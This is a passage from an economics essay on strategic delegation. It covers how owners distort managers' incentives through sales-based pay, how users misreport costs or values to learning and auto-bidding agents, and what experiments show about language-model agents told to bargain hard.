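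It is unclear why principals distorted their agents' goals in the Netherlands but refused to in Berlin. Agents in weak positions resisted aggressive rivals in both experiments, but in Potters and Yang's Dutch experiment they didn't resist strongly enough to make competitive contracts clearly unprofitable. Potters and Yang also let principals try small distortions, while owners in the Berlin experiment could offer only the full equilibrium bonus or none.

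Delegation can also protect a principal from retaliation. Huck and colleagues describe an ultimatum game experiment that Fershtman and Gneezy published in 2001. In this game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers earned significantly more when they used a delegate. Responders may have been less willing to punish a low offer because refusing it would also hurt the delegate. In other experiments that Potters and Yang cite, people used delegates to avoid being blamed or feeling responsible for an unfair decision. Someone who hires a tough agent may therefore not be trying to influence a rival.

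### What executives' pay can reveal

Real companies have much more at stake than students, but researchers cannot assign them contracts at random. *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation* (1999) found that the link mentioned earlier between executives' pay and rivals' profits was stronger in more competitive industries. Aggarwal and Samwick argued that owners were trying to soften competition, which would be the opposite of a delegation race.

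In a 2006 study, Kedia separated industries by whether a firm gains less or more from extra sales when its rivals sell more. The theory predicts aggressive contracts in industries where the firm gains less. Potters and Yang report that she found executives' pay in those industries depended more on sales and less on profit.

Both results come from comparing industries that differ in many other ways. *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay* criticises them for relying on such comparisons without any outside change in the conditions under which firms write contracts. Potters and Yang note that pay could also affect how an industry competes. If managers fight for sales because their contracts reward sales, a researcher who classifies the industry by their behaviour may mistake an effect of pay for its cause.

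It is also hard to tell how much executives' pay depends on how rival firms perform. Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen (2025), in *Crushing the Competition*, observe that companies often say they judge managers against other firms, yet managers' pay has little correlation with competitors' performance.

### The 2006 disclosure rule

In 2006 the US Securities and Exchange Commission introduced a rule requiring listed companies to explain how they set top executives' pay, including the performance measures behind bonuses. Few companies had given such details before, and those that did often didn't follow the plans they had announced. If rivals respond only to contracts they can see and trust, the rule should have given some firms a new reason to reward executives for revenue.

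Bloomfield (2021), in *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment*, found that large firms in industries with quantity-type competition added revenue-based pay to their chief executives' contracts. The details that follow come from his 2018 dissertation, *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, which covers 866 firms from 2002 to 2009, with 4,156 yearly observations of whether a chief executive had any pay tied to a sales target.

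Bloomfield first sorted 48 industries into those with quantity-type competition, where firms' actions are strategic substitutes, and those with price-type competition, where they are strategic complements. He did this in three ways. One adapted Kedia's method, another used the importance of factories and equipment, which are slow to change, and the third used how little firms spent on research and advertising to set their products apart.

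| Comparison | Difference in revenue-based pay |
|---|---|
| Larger and smaller firms with quantity-type competition | More than 15% of firms with above-median market shares adopted it in their first year under the rule, and less than 7% of the others |
| Larger firms with quantity-type competition, covered from 2006 or from 2007 | Its use rose by 10 to 13 percentage points more in 2006 at the firms already covered |
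| Larger firms with price-type competition, covered from 2006 or from 2007 | No clear difference |
| Firms with quantity-type and price-type competition | Each doubling of market share went with a rise that was 2 to 4 points greater under quantity-type competition |

Companies whose financial year ended after 15 December had to comply for 2006, and the rest a year later, which made the comparison between 2006 and 2007 possible. The later group's use of revenue-based pay did not rise in 2006 but jumped by about 12 points in 2007. Another event that affected all large companies in 2006 would not explain this delay. Companies with different year-ends may differ in other ways, but those differences would also have to explain why each group's jump came in the year it had to comply.

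Another possible explanation is that the rule only made existing bonuses visible. Bloomfield left out the roughly 8% of observations where the company's description was too vague to tell whether it rewarded revenue. Better reporting should also have revealed more bonuses at small firms and in price-type industries, but the increase was concentrated where the theory predicted it.

Boards might also have changed contracts for ordinary reasons. If costs became less predictable, for example, a board could reward revenue so that executives' pay didn't depend on costs they couldn't control. Such reasons would probably have affected other parts of the contract too, but Bloomfield found no similar change in the use of earnings or cash-flow targets, or in the proportion of pay that came on top of salary. These checks make the ordinary explanations less likely, though they can't rule out all of them.

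The sorting of industries is a weaker part of the evidence. Bloomfield's three methods agree on only 21 of the 48 industries. For example, two of them class car makers as price-type, while the third classes them as quantity-type. But he got similar results with all three, and random sorting mistakes would usually hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

The rule better explains why contracts changed than why companies reward revenue in the first place. Bloomfield's summary figures imply that over the whole period, using his version of Kedia's method, about 24% of chief executives in quantity-type industries had revenue-based pay, compared with about 40% in price-type industries. The theory predicts the opposite, because owners who compete on price should want softer managers. Boards must often have other reasons for rewarding revenue, so strategic delegation can explain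 at most part of the practice.

Most firms in quantity-type industries also did not use revenue-based pay. About 15% had it before the rule, and roughly another 10% adopted it in the first year. Firms may have held back partly because large investors often own shares in several competitors. In the quantity market described earlier, a bonus at one firm costs the rival more than it earns the firm, so an investor with equal stakes in both would lose. *Common Ownership, Executive Compensation, and Product Market Competition* (Bloomfield, Friedman and Kim, 2024) studies revenue-based pay as one way such investors might influence competition.

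### Whether real rivals back down

Revenue-based pay helps an owner only if it changes what the manager does and the rival responds. Bloomfield found that chief executives narrowly met their minimum revenue target about ten times as often as they narrowly missed it, which suggests that they care about the target. Firms that adopted revenue-based pay also had production costs about 5% higher relative to their assets, whether or not their contracts were public.

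By contrast, firms' production costs were linked to their rivals' pay contracts only when those contracts were public. In quantity-type industries after the rule, a one-standard-deviation increase in rivals' use of revenue-based pay was associated with a 2.6% fall in a firm's own production costs. Bloomfield found no evidence of this before the rule. The theory predicts this pattern, but it is weaker evidence than the comparisons of contracts because firms choose when to adopt revenue-based pay. A company might adopt it because it expects to grow at its rivals' expense, in which case its rivals would have shrunk anyway.

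Bonuses do not always change behaviour. In *Strategic incentives in intermediary markets*, Thon, Gürtler and colleagues (2024) tested randomly assigned bonuses with a large European travel company and 1,257 independent travel agencies in Germany that also sold competitors' holidays. An extra €6 per customer had no discernible effect on bookings when the company paid it to the agencies' owners. Giving the same amount to sales staff as travel vouchers raised bookings only at agencies that had been earning lower commissions. Faster telephone support for the staff raised bookings overall.

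The travel experiment shows that an incentive can fail to reach the person who makes the decisions. A rival that knows this would have little reason to respond to the incentive. However, the experiment did not test a delegation race, because only one company changed its incentives and the main outcomes did not include its competitors' reactions.

The students in Berlin resisted aggressive rivals, while the companies in Bloomfield's data seem to have made room for them. Differences in size could help explain this. The shift towards revenue-based pay was strongest among firms with large market shares, and a small company may accept a dominant rival more readily than a student accepts earning less than an identical player. This would fit Huck and colleagues' suggestion that the theory might work better when firms are unequal. Company managers may also be less willing than students to give up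 profit to punish a rival, because they answer to shareholders. These studies don't directly support either explanation, because none varied only the firms' relative size or only the managers' accountability.

Bloomfield's published article also reports that production spending rose and margins fell in the years when large firms added revenue-based pay. A delegation race would produce both changes, but lower margins do not necessarily mean lower profits, because firms may sell more. To measure any lost profit, researchers would need to estimate what the same firms would have earned if none of them had rewarded revenue.

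## Users who give their learning agents false costs or values

A sales bonus makes a manager act as if each unit cost less to produce than it does. The user of a software agent could get the same effect by entering a falsely low cost. Kolumbus and Nisan's *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) showed that users can gain from such lies even when their agents are trying to earn them as much as possible. In quantity competition, such lies lead to the same race as managers' bonuses do.

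### A game between users

In Kolumbus and Nisan's model, each user enters a private number, such as a production cost, into a learning agent. The agents then play the same game against each other many times, and each tries to maximise profit based on the number its user entered. The users' actual earnings depend on their true costs. The users are therefore principals in a delegation game, and the distortion is the gap between the reported cost and the true one.

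The agents learn by minimising regret. An agent's regret is the extra profit it would have earned by using the best single action in every round, given what the other agents did. If an agent earned 900 over 1,000 rounds but would have earned 1,000 by making 6 units every time, its regret is 100, or 0.1 per round. A regret-minimising agent adjusts its behaviour so that its regret per round approaches zero as the game goes on.

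The regret calculation takes the rival's past actions as given, so it leaves out the possibility that the rival's agent would have learned to produce less if the user's agent had consistently produced more. A user who understands how both agents learn can exploit that response by entering a false cost.

In quantity competition with linear demand and constant unit costs, the average play of regret-minimising agents converges to the Nash equilibrium for the reported costs. Kolumbus and Nisan could therefore calculate the users' profits without specifying the learning algorithm. This is not possible in every game, because the play of some regret-minimising agents never converges when more than one long-run outcome is possible.

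### How both users end up worse off

In Kolumbus and Nisan's main example, the price is 1 minus total output and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If the users report costs of x₁ and x₂, agent 1 learns to produce

q₁ = (1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3,

and the price is (1 + x₁ + x₂)/3. User 1's true profit is this output times the difference between the price and 1/2. The report that maximises it is

x₁ = (2 − x₂)/4.

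If user 2 honestly reports 1/2, user 1 does best by reporting 3/8. If each user chooses the best report given the other's, both report 2/5.

| Reported costs | Outputs | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

A user who lies alone earns 1/32 instead of 1/36, but when both lie, each earns only 1/50, which is 28% less than if neither had lied. The loss is the same when both owners pay sales bonuses, because reporting a cost 1/10 too low works like a bonus of 1/10 per unit.

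A false report can affect the rival's agent even if the rival never sees it, because the agent learns from the outputs. Suppose both users have reported a cost of 2/5 and user 1 secretly switches to the true cost. As with a bonus cancelled in secret, user 1 gains at first, earning 0.0225 per round instead of 0.02. But once agent 2 has learned to produce more, user 1 earns only about 0.018. The switch therefore helps user 1 only temporarily, unless user 1 can keep changing the report faster than agent 2 learns.

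A user needs to know something about the rival to choose the best false report. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) studied a player who chooses every action against a regret-minimising opponent, and so has more control than a user who enters just one number. They proved that if the player knows neither the opponent's payoffs nor its algorithm, no strategy guarantees the player what it could earn as a Stackelberg leader.

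Users may also be able to change more than a cost. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) models firms that choose how fast their pricing algorithms learn. It assumes that prices end up at the same competitive level however fast the algorithms learn, so the firms compete over the profits they earn before prices reach that level. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider people who choose the goals of AI agents that bargain for them. They warn that this could become a "race to the bottom", but leave it as an open question.

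### When lying does not hurt both users

Kolumbus and Nisan assume that users cannot report a negative cost, so users whose true cost is zero cannot understate it. If two users both have zero costs, both tell the truth and neither loses anything. If both have a cost of 0.1, both report zero and lose about 14% of their profits, half of what they would lose if they could report any number. Limiting what users can report can therefore weaken the race.

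A user with much lower costs can drive the other out of the market. Suppose the true costs are 0.3 and 0.6. If both report honestly, the low-cost user earns 0.111 and the other earns 0.001. In equilibrium, the low-cost user reports 0.2, which lowers the price to 0.6, the other user's cost. The other user can no longer make a profit and stops producing, while the low-cost user's profit rises to 0.12.

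One user can gain even if both keep producing, although Kolumbus and Nisan state that neither does. Their formulas imply that with true costs of 0.6 and 0.7, the users report 0.48 and 0.68 in equilibrium. Both still produce, and the low-cost user's profit rises from 0.0278 to 0.0288. This agrees with the earlier finding that a firm with a large enough cost advantage can gain even when both owners use sales bonuses.

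In other kinds of games, lying can help both users. In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, a user has an action that is best whatever the other side does. An honest agent learns to play it, and the user earns 2. By exaggerating the value of the other action, the user can make the agent play it part of the time, which leads the rival's agent to respond in a way that is better for the user. When both users misreport, they earn almost 3 and almost 4, both more than if they had been honest.

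Lying can also leave profits unchanged. Suppose one player wants the two actions to match and the other wants them to differ. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example of such a game, honest users earn 1/5 and 1/3. The first could earn 1/3 by lying while the other stayed honest, but when both choose their best false reports, they again earn 1/5 and 1/3. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that such reports leave both users with their honest profits in every game of this type with two players and two actions each.

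### Why the safer auction format changes

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. People who bid for themselves can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them. In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids, so people have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found that when users instead report their values to learning agents, honest reporting is best in the first-price format but not in the second-price one.

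Suppose two agents compete in a long series of second-price auctions, with reported values of 1 and 0.5. The first agent soon learns to bid above 0.5 and wins every time. The second agent then has no bid that would earn it anything, so it has no reason to keep bidding 0.5. Its bids stay spread between 0 and 0.5, so the winner pays only about 0.27 on average.

Now suppose the first user's true value is 0.4. If the user reported it honestly, they would always lose to the agent with a value of 0.5. By reporting 1, the user wins every auction at an average price of 0.27 and gains about 0.13 each time, while the rival loses auctions it would otherwise have won.

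In a first-price auction, the agent with the higher reported value learns to bid just above the other's reported value. The winning user therefore pays about the second-highest reported value, as in a second-price auction with honest bids. Exaggerating would only win the user extra items that cost more than they are worth to that user. Kolumbus and Nisan proved this for two bidders whose agents rarely repeat actions that have done badly, provided the agents' average behaviour settles down.

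The result does not extend to every auction in which winners pay their own bids. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated an auction of this kind that sells two advertising slots at once to two users with the same value. In equilibrium, one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other understates somewhat. The seller's share of the total value falls from 31% with honest reports to 11%. The users as a group gain and the seller loses, whereas in the quantity market misreporting makes both users poorer.

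### Advertisers and automated bidders

Many advertisers already use automated bidders. According to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024), an advertiser can enter a daily budget, a target for the average cost of each sale or sign-up, or a target return on spending. The system then bids in the individual auctions.

Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, showed that advertisers can gain by misreporting budgets or cost targets in both first-price and second-price auctions. In one example, two advertisers compete for four slots in second-price auctions. The first has a budget of 20 and the second has 49. They value the slots as follows.

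| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

If both report their true budgets, there is an equilibrium in which advertiser 1 wins slots 1 and 2, worth 42.1, for about 19. If advertiser 1 instead reports a budget of 10, the bidders can reach an equilibrium in which it wins the first three slots, worth 72.1, for 10. Advertiser 1's system now bids the full value of each slot instead of 70% of it. Advertiser 2 would therefore have to pay 50 for slots 3 and 4 together, just over its budget, so it takes only slot 4. The seller's revenue falls from about 54 to 30.

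As an exception, Alimohammadi and colleagues found that honesty is best in first-price auctions if each system must bid the same multiple of value for every slot. But other ways of bidding are more profitable, so advertisers might split their campaigns to get around this requirement. The researchers also found that, when there are two advertisers, they have less reason to lie if they value the same slots highly and so compete intensely for all of them.

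Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, found that an advertiser in a second-price market can end up with more value by setting a higher target return than it needs. The stricter target makes its automated bidding system bid less, which lowers some rivals' costs and leads them to change their own bids. In one example, these changes eventually give the advertiser more of the slot it wanted. In their first-price model, advertisers do best to report their true targets.

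These results depend partly on how we compare uncertain outcomes. In the example with four slots, an honest report could also have led to the better equilibrium. Alimohammadi and colleagues count an auction as encouraging honesty only if the worst outcome after an honest report is at least as good as the best outcome after any lie. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Liaw and Zhu, 2025) instead compares worst outcomes with worst outcomes, or best with best. Liaw and Zhu found that, by either standard, an advertiser with a cost target has no reason to understate it in a second-price auction. If each system must bid a fixed multiple of value, their proof covers only two advertisers, and it does not cover budgets.

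### When to tell an agent the truth

*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) gives a more general answer. It compares the action an agent takes after an honest report with the best action that any report could have made it take. The difference in payoff is the most the user can gain by lying, so honesty is best exactly when an honest report already leads to that best action.

If an agent simply bids whatever value its user reports, the user should be honest in a second-price auction, where bidding the true value is best. In a first-price auction, bidding the true value leaves the user with no profit, so the user should report a lower value. Kolumbus and Nisan's result is the opposite because their agents learn what to bid.

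Dube's theorem assumes that the other agents' behaviour is fixed, but in the quantity market, giving an agent a false cost raises the user's profit only because the rival's agent learns to produce less. The theorem covers this case only if we treat the agent's whole course of play, including its effect on the rival's learning, as a single action.

Dube also tested the incentive to lie with 25 commercial language models that bid in a simulated first-price auction. Without the models' knowledge, a cap reduced the part of each bid above 40 by 60%. For a client with a value of 200, the best bid was 100. If the client reported honestly and the model bid 100, the cap would cut the bid to 64, so the client would do better to report about 380. Exaggerating left the client better off with every model. But Dube imposed the cap and chose the reports, and the rival's bids did not respond, so the test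 doesn't show how real users behave or whether a race would follow.

False information can help a player even when it acts for itself rather than through an agent. In *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026) proved that in some games a player does better by acting on a wrong forecast than on the truth, because the forecast changes how opponents respond.

### Whether advertisers really do this

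None of these studies shows advertisers misreporting their targets or budgets in a deployed market. The subtitle of Li and Tang's paper mentions evidence from online advertising, but their results on misreporting come from constructed examples and simulated markets. Kolumbus and Nisan cite data from large advertising auctions in which bids are largely consistent with regret minimisation. These data support their assumption about how bidders learn, but do not show whether anyone enters false values.

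Misreporting would be hard to detect, because a platform sees the budget an advertiser enters but not the most it is willing to spend. Even proof of false reports would not show that advertisers were trying to influence rivals. The platform usually supplies the bidding system and also profits from the advertiser's spending, so an advertiser might enter a low budget because it does not trust the system with a larger one.

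## Language-model agents told to bargain hard

Users can make a language-model agent aggressive by telling it to bargain hard, without entering a false cost. One participant in an experiment told theirs to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Such instructions could start a race only if users gained from them, or believed they did. So far, experiments have found little sign that a tough instruction by itself gets a user better terms, and few have tested what happens when both sides give one.

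Companies and individuals already use agents to negotiate. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them for supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart's agents handle small contracts with thousands of suppliers. On Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, an agent called FishBargain bargains for individual sellers. These users could distort their agents' goals, but the examples don't show how often they do.

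### Aggressive instructions in Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the AI company's employees let agents built on its Claude models trade their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents traded in four parallel markets, but the employees carried out the deals from only one, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

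Anthropic then had Claude read the interviews to find out who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell an item. Their items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also asked for about $26 more to begin with. After accounting for asking prices, the difference was only about $1, which could easily have been chance. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less either, but the estimate for buyers is imprecise, and they may have saved up to about $3 on items that sold for $20 on average.

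Controlling for asking prices could also hide part of the effect, because a seller who would accept $20 for a lamp but tells the agent to ask for $50 is already bargaining hard. But the aggressive sellers may have had better things to sell. Employees chose their own instructions, so the data are not enough to separate these explanations.

The setting was also unusually friendly. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and one asked for an agent that would not come across as a haggler. Strangers with more money at stake might respond differently to an aggressive agent.

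The choice of model mattered more than the instructions. In two of the markets, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Participants did not seem to notice and rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

A stronger model pursues the same goal more effectively, so paying for one is not a distortion. The spending could still be wasteful. If buyer and seller both upgrade, the two effects nearly cancel and the price ends up only about $0.23 higher, but both have to pay for the better model. A stronger model's advantage may also depend on its opponent. Liang and Xu found that when models from different companies negotiated, the more capable one did not reliably get the larger share.

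### Warm and dominant agents in a competition

A competition in February 2025 tested a much wider range of instructions. Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues invited people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, as Walsh describes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. The preliminary round had 254 agents and the final had 197, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model. Every agent negotiated with every other, producing more than 180,000 negotiations.

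In the preliminary round, the agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final, they bargained over a job contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair. Each contract covered several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on the ones that mattered less to them.

The organisers had another model rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding the other side's needs) and for dominance (being firm and pushing for one's own interests). An agent could score highly on both. The next table shows the organisers' estimates of how an agent's results changed with 50 more points on either scale.

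| Exercise | Average result | 50 more points of warmth | 50 more points of dominance | Warmth, if there was a deal | Dominance, if there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $37 | +$6 | No clear effect | −$6 | No clear effect |
| Chair | $28 | +$3 | +$3 | No clear effect | +$4 |
| Job contract | 1,634 points | +112 | No clear effect | −33 | +28 |
| Rental contract | 1,900 points | +226 | No clear effect | −90 | No clear effect |

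Between 25% and 37% of negotiations ended without a deal, depending on the exercise. Warmer agents reached deals more often, which more than made up for the slightly worse terms they tended to accept. Dominant agents were not clearly more or less likely to reach a deal. A firm instruction can still give a user an advantage, since dominant agents earned more overall in the chair exercise, but they did not in the other three.

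MIT Sloan describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was told to "secure the best deal for yourself using ruthless tactics". Other agents often walked away from it, so it gained little. "Therapist 2.0", which combined sympathetic listening with an instruction to get as much value as possible, did better, both reaching deals and getting good terms. According to Walsh, Curhan thinks warmth may matter less when the other side has very poor alternatives and so has little choice but to stay.

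These are correlations, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. Warmth and dominance together explain at most 1% of the variation in agents' earnings across negotiations. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may react differently to pressure.

Participants moved towards tougher agents after the organisers told them how their agents had done in the preliminary round compared with the others. Among the 157 people whom the organisers tracked across both rounds, warmth fell on average and dominance rose, even though warmth had helped in the preliminary round and dominance had not. Participants may have been preparing for the new exercises, but the change resembles what Potters and Yang saw in their laboratory, where principals chose more aggressive agents than was in their own interest. Users might therefore start a race even if tough instructions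 do not help them.

### Instructions that change who gets more

Other research has found larger effects from what users write. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf, and then matched the agents with different counterparts. Who wrote the instructions mattered at least as much as the information or code the agents shared, so good instructions can give one user an advantage over another. The study's term for the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own goals is "machine fluency". But a fluent user brings the agent's goal closer to their own, which is the opposite of distorting it.

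Liang and Xu came closer to testing a distortion. In their experiments, nine language models negotiated supply contracts 9,840 times, and most agents' instructions included a number for patience. Each round of delay multiplied the value of a deal by that number, so with a patience of 0.9, a deal in the third round was worth 81% of what it was worth in the first. A user can give the agent a higher number than their true one, which makes it bargain as if delay reduced the deal's value less. Both agents knew both numbers, so a false number worked like a published contract.

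The researchers set one agent's patience to 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9 while keeping the other's at 0.9, and calculated what the first agent's user would earn given that user's true patience. The table shows how many of the nine models did best on average with each setting.

| User's role and true patience | Understating was best | The truth was best | Overstating was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, 0.7 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
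| Buyer, 0.7 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Seller, 0.9 | 0 | 9 | Not tested |
| Buyer, 0.9 | 5 | 4 | Not tested |

Sellers with a true patience of 0.7 therefore usually gained from an agent that was more willing to hold out than they were. This is the clearest evidence here that a tougher objective can help the user who gives it. For buyers, whether the agent should be more or less willing to hold out than they were depended on the model. Liang and Xu identified the best settings after seeing the results, so a user who had to choose in advance might gain less.

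A tough agent gains more if the other side's agent gives way, and language models may not readily give way. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators, including in situations where one side had more power. People adapted to the situation, while the models, however strong their position, held to fixed targets near one end of the range of possible deals. If an agent's target does not depend on its opponent, a tougher opponent cannot get better terms from it and only risks losing the deal.

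### Agents trained to earn more

An agent can also become aggressive without any instruction to be so. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model to buy products from another model. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high reward. Here the reward for a deal was

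(budget − price)/(budget − seller's cost),

which is the buyer's share of the possible gain. With a budget of $50 and a seller's cost of $30, for example, a price of $35 earned 0.75. The buyer got nothing if there was no deal, and lost 1 if it offered more than its budget.

The buyer soon learned to open with very low offers, which for a while were so low that the seller kept walking away and the deal rate fell. The buyer then raised its opening offers slightly, and later learned to start low again while keeping the seller in the conversation. By the end it reached a deal in 92% of the test cases where a deal was possible and earned an average reward of 0.77. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 earned 0.40 in the same test.

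The trained buyer also did well against a stronger seller. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, it earned 0.41, compared with 0.18 for a GPT-5.4 buyer. However, it reached deals only 75% of the time, while the GPT-5.4 buyer did so 91% of the time. The seller lost more than the buyer gained, so the two sides together got less of what was available.

This training did not distort the agent's goal either, because it rewarded exactly what the buyer wanted. It made the agent a more skilled negotiator. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) likewise found that purpose-built statistical programs earned more than people or language models by making aggressive proposals, even though many of these failed. Users may therefore get aggressive agents just by asking for ones that earn as much as possible.

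### When both sides bargain hard

There is much less evidence on whether both users lose when both have tough agents. Anthropic reports separate results for aggressive sellers and aggressive buyers, but not for deals between the two. The negotiation competition included many pairs of dominant agents, but its main analysis averages each agent's results over all its opponents.

The competition's estimates still give some idea of how an agent's warmth and dominance affect both sides. In the rental exercise, 50 more points of warmth raised an agent's own result by 226 points and the pair's combined result by about 520, so the other side gained almost 300. If the effects of each agent's warmth can be added together, two users who both chose warmer agents would both gain, much like price-setting firms that both hire softer managers. Dominance had no clear effect on the combined result. Among pairs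 that reached a deal, 50 more points of dominance lowered it by only about 17 points out of roughly 5,500.

When the two sides bargain only over a price, every extra dollar for one comes from the other. If two dominant agents reach deals as often as two ordinary ones, their efforts cancel out and both users do as well as they would with ordinary agents. Both users do worse only if deals fail more often or take longer.

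When Liang and Xu removed the cost of delay from both agents' instructions, negotiations took an average of 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39, and the deals themselves were about as valuable as before. For two users with a true patience of 0.9, the extra delay would reduce their earnings by about 6%. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring a loss to both users. But Liang and Xu did not test whether one user would gain by making this change alone, and they left the case where both users choose their agents' patience to future research.

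Liu and colleagues tested their trained buyer against a seller told to refuse nearly all offers. The buyer's reward fell from 0.77 to 0.12. Their comparison covers only the buyer's results, so it does not show whether stubbornness helped the seller or hurt both sides.

### An experiment that would test for a race

Researchers could test for a race by randomly giving each side's agent either ordinary or tough instructions. They would need to know what each deal was really worth to the users, and to include failed and delayed deals in the results.

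Suppose a deal would give a buyer and a seller a combined gain of $80. Two ordinary agents reach a deal 70% of the time and split the gain evenly, so each user earns $28 on average. If only one agent is tough, they reach a deal 65% of the time and the tough agent gets 60% of the gain. If both are tough, they reach a deal 60% of the time and split the gain evenly.

| | Seller's agent is ordinary | Seller's agent is tough |
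|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent is ordinary | Buyer earns $28, seller earns $28 | Buyer earns $20.80, seller earns $31.20 |
| Buyer's agent is tough | Buyer earns $31.20, seller earns $20.80 | Buyer earns $24, seller earns $24 |

With these numbers, the users are in a race: both choose tough agents, and each earns $24 instead of $28. The result depends on how often two tough agents reach a deal. At 70% or more, neither user would lose. Below 52%, a user facing a tough agent would do better with an ordinary one, so the game would be hawk-dove instead. The experiment would therefore have to pair tough agents with each other, because this rate can't be inferred from trials with only one tough agent.

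In the competition's chair exercise, results typically varied by about $31 from one negotiation to the next, so the experiment would need about 1,600 negotiations for each of the four combinations to have an 80% chance of detecting a $3 difference between any two. At the organisers' estimated cost of 39 cents per 1,000 chair negotiations, the whole experiment would cost less than $3. Researchers should also use many versions of each instruction, since a single tough prompt might fail just because it was badly written.

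A second stage could let people choose their agents' instructions over several rounds, with their own earnings at stake. This would show whether users move towards tough agents and whether they switch back when toughness doesn't raise their earnings. Researchers could show some participants' instructions to the other side and keep the rest hidden. If people chose tough agents mainly when the other side could see the instructions, they would probably be trying to influence their rivals. If hiding the instructions made no difference, they might just believe that tough bargaining works.

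## How configuring an AI agent differs from hiring a manager

An owner can give an AI agent an unusual objective by typing a sentence, which is far easier than finding a manager who already has that objective. But with an agent, it is harder to convince a rival that the objective will last, and to be sure the agent will pursue it at all. The first difference makes a delegation race more likely, and the other two make it less likely.

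### What a rival can see and trust

A listed US company has to explain how it sets its top executives' pay, but the instructions it gives an AI agent normally stay private. The agent's developer may add its own instructions, called a system prompt, and Hadfield and Koh note that developers generally hide these too. Even the user may therefore not know everything that shapes the agent's behaviour. As with managers' contracts, secrecy weakens the race unless rivals can infer the agent's objective from its actions.

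Owners can also make an agent more transparent than any manager by publishing its code, which lets rival agents read it before they act. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed that when programs can read each other's code, cooperation is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. For example, each program could cooperate if the other's code is identical to its own, and defect otherwise. If one owner then switched to a more aggressive program, the other's program would defect. Readable code can therefore support cooperation as well as make threats credible.

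Language models are much harder to read than ordinary code, because they consist of billions of numbers with no objective written out. Even a rival that could also see the prompt might not be able to tell what the agent will do without knowing how the firm runs it. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested agents that sold identical goods, where theory predicts prices close to cost. Agents that saw the full price history and set a new price every period could keep prices high against each other. Agents that worked from summaries and revised their pricing only every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price.

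Users can rewrite a prompt in seconds at almost no cost, which weakens any commitment. In the quantity market described earlier, bonuses of 12 were credible only if replacing a contract cost an owner more than 36.

A platform could make prompts credible by locking them, as Anthropic did in its trading experiment. But people may use locked agents to cooperate rather than to fight. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people cooperated more when they delegated decisions to agents. Delegation seemed to work as a commitment because participants could not change course mid-game or react emotionally to what others did.

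### Cheap, extreme and easy to copy

A manager has to accept the job and may bargain over the terms. As we saw earlier, once managers have more than a third of the bargaining power over their bonuses, two owners can both stick to rewarding profit and avoid the race. An AI agent does not bargain over its own objective, so owners who use AI agents can't avoid the race this way.

Because an AI agent's settings are easy to change, small gains also become worth pursuing. In the earlier price-setting market, an owner who was the only one to hire a softer manager gained less than 1%. That would hardly justify recruiting an unusual manager, but it could justify changing a setting. This ease can therefore encourage softer competition as well as aggression.

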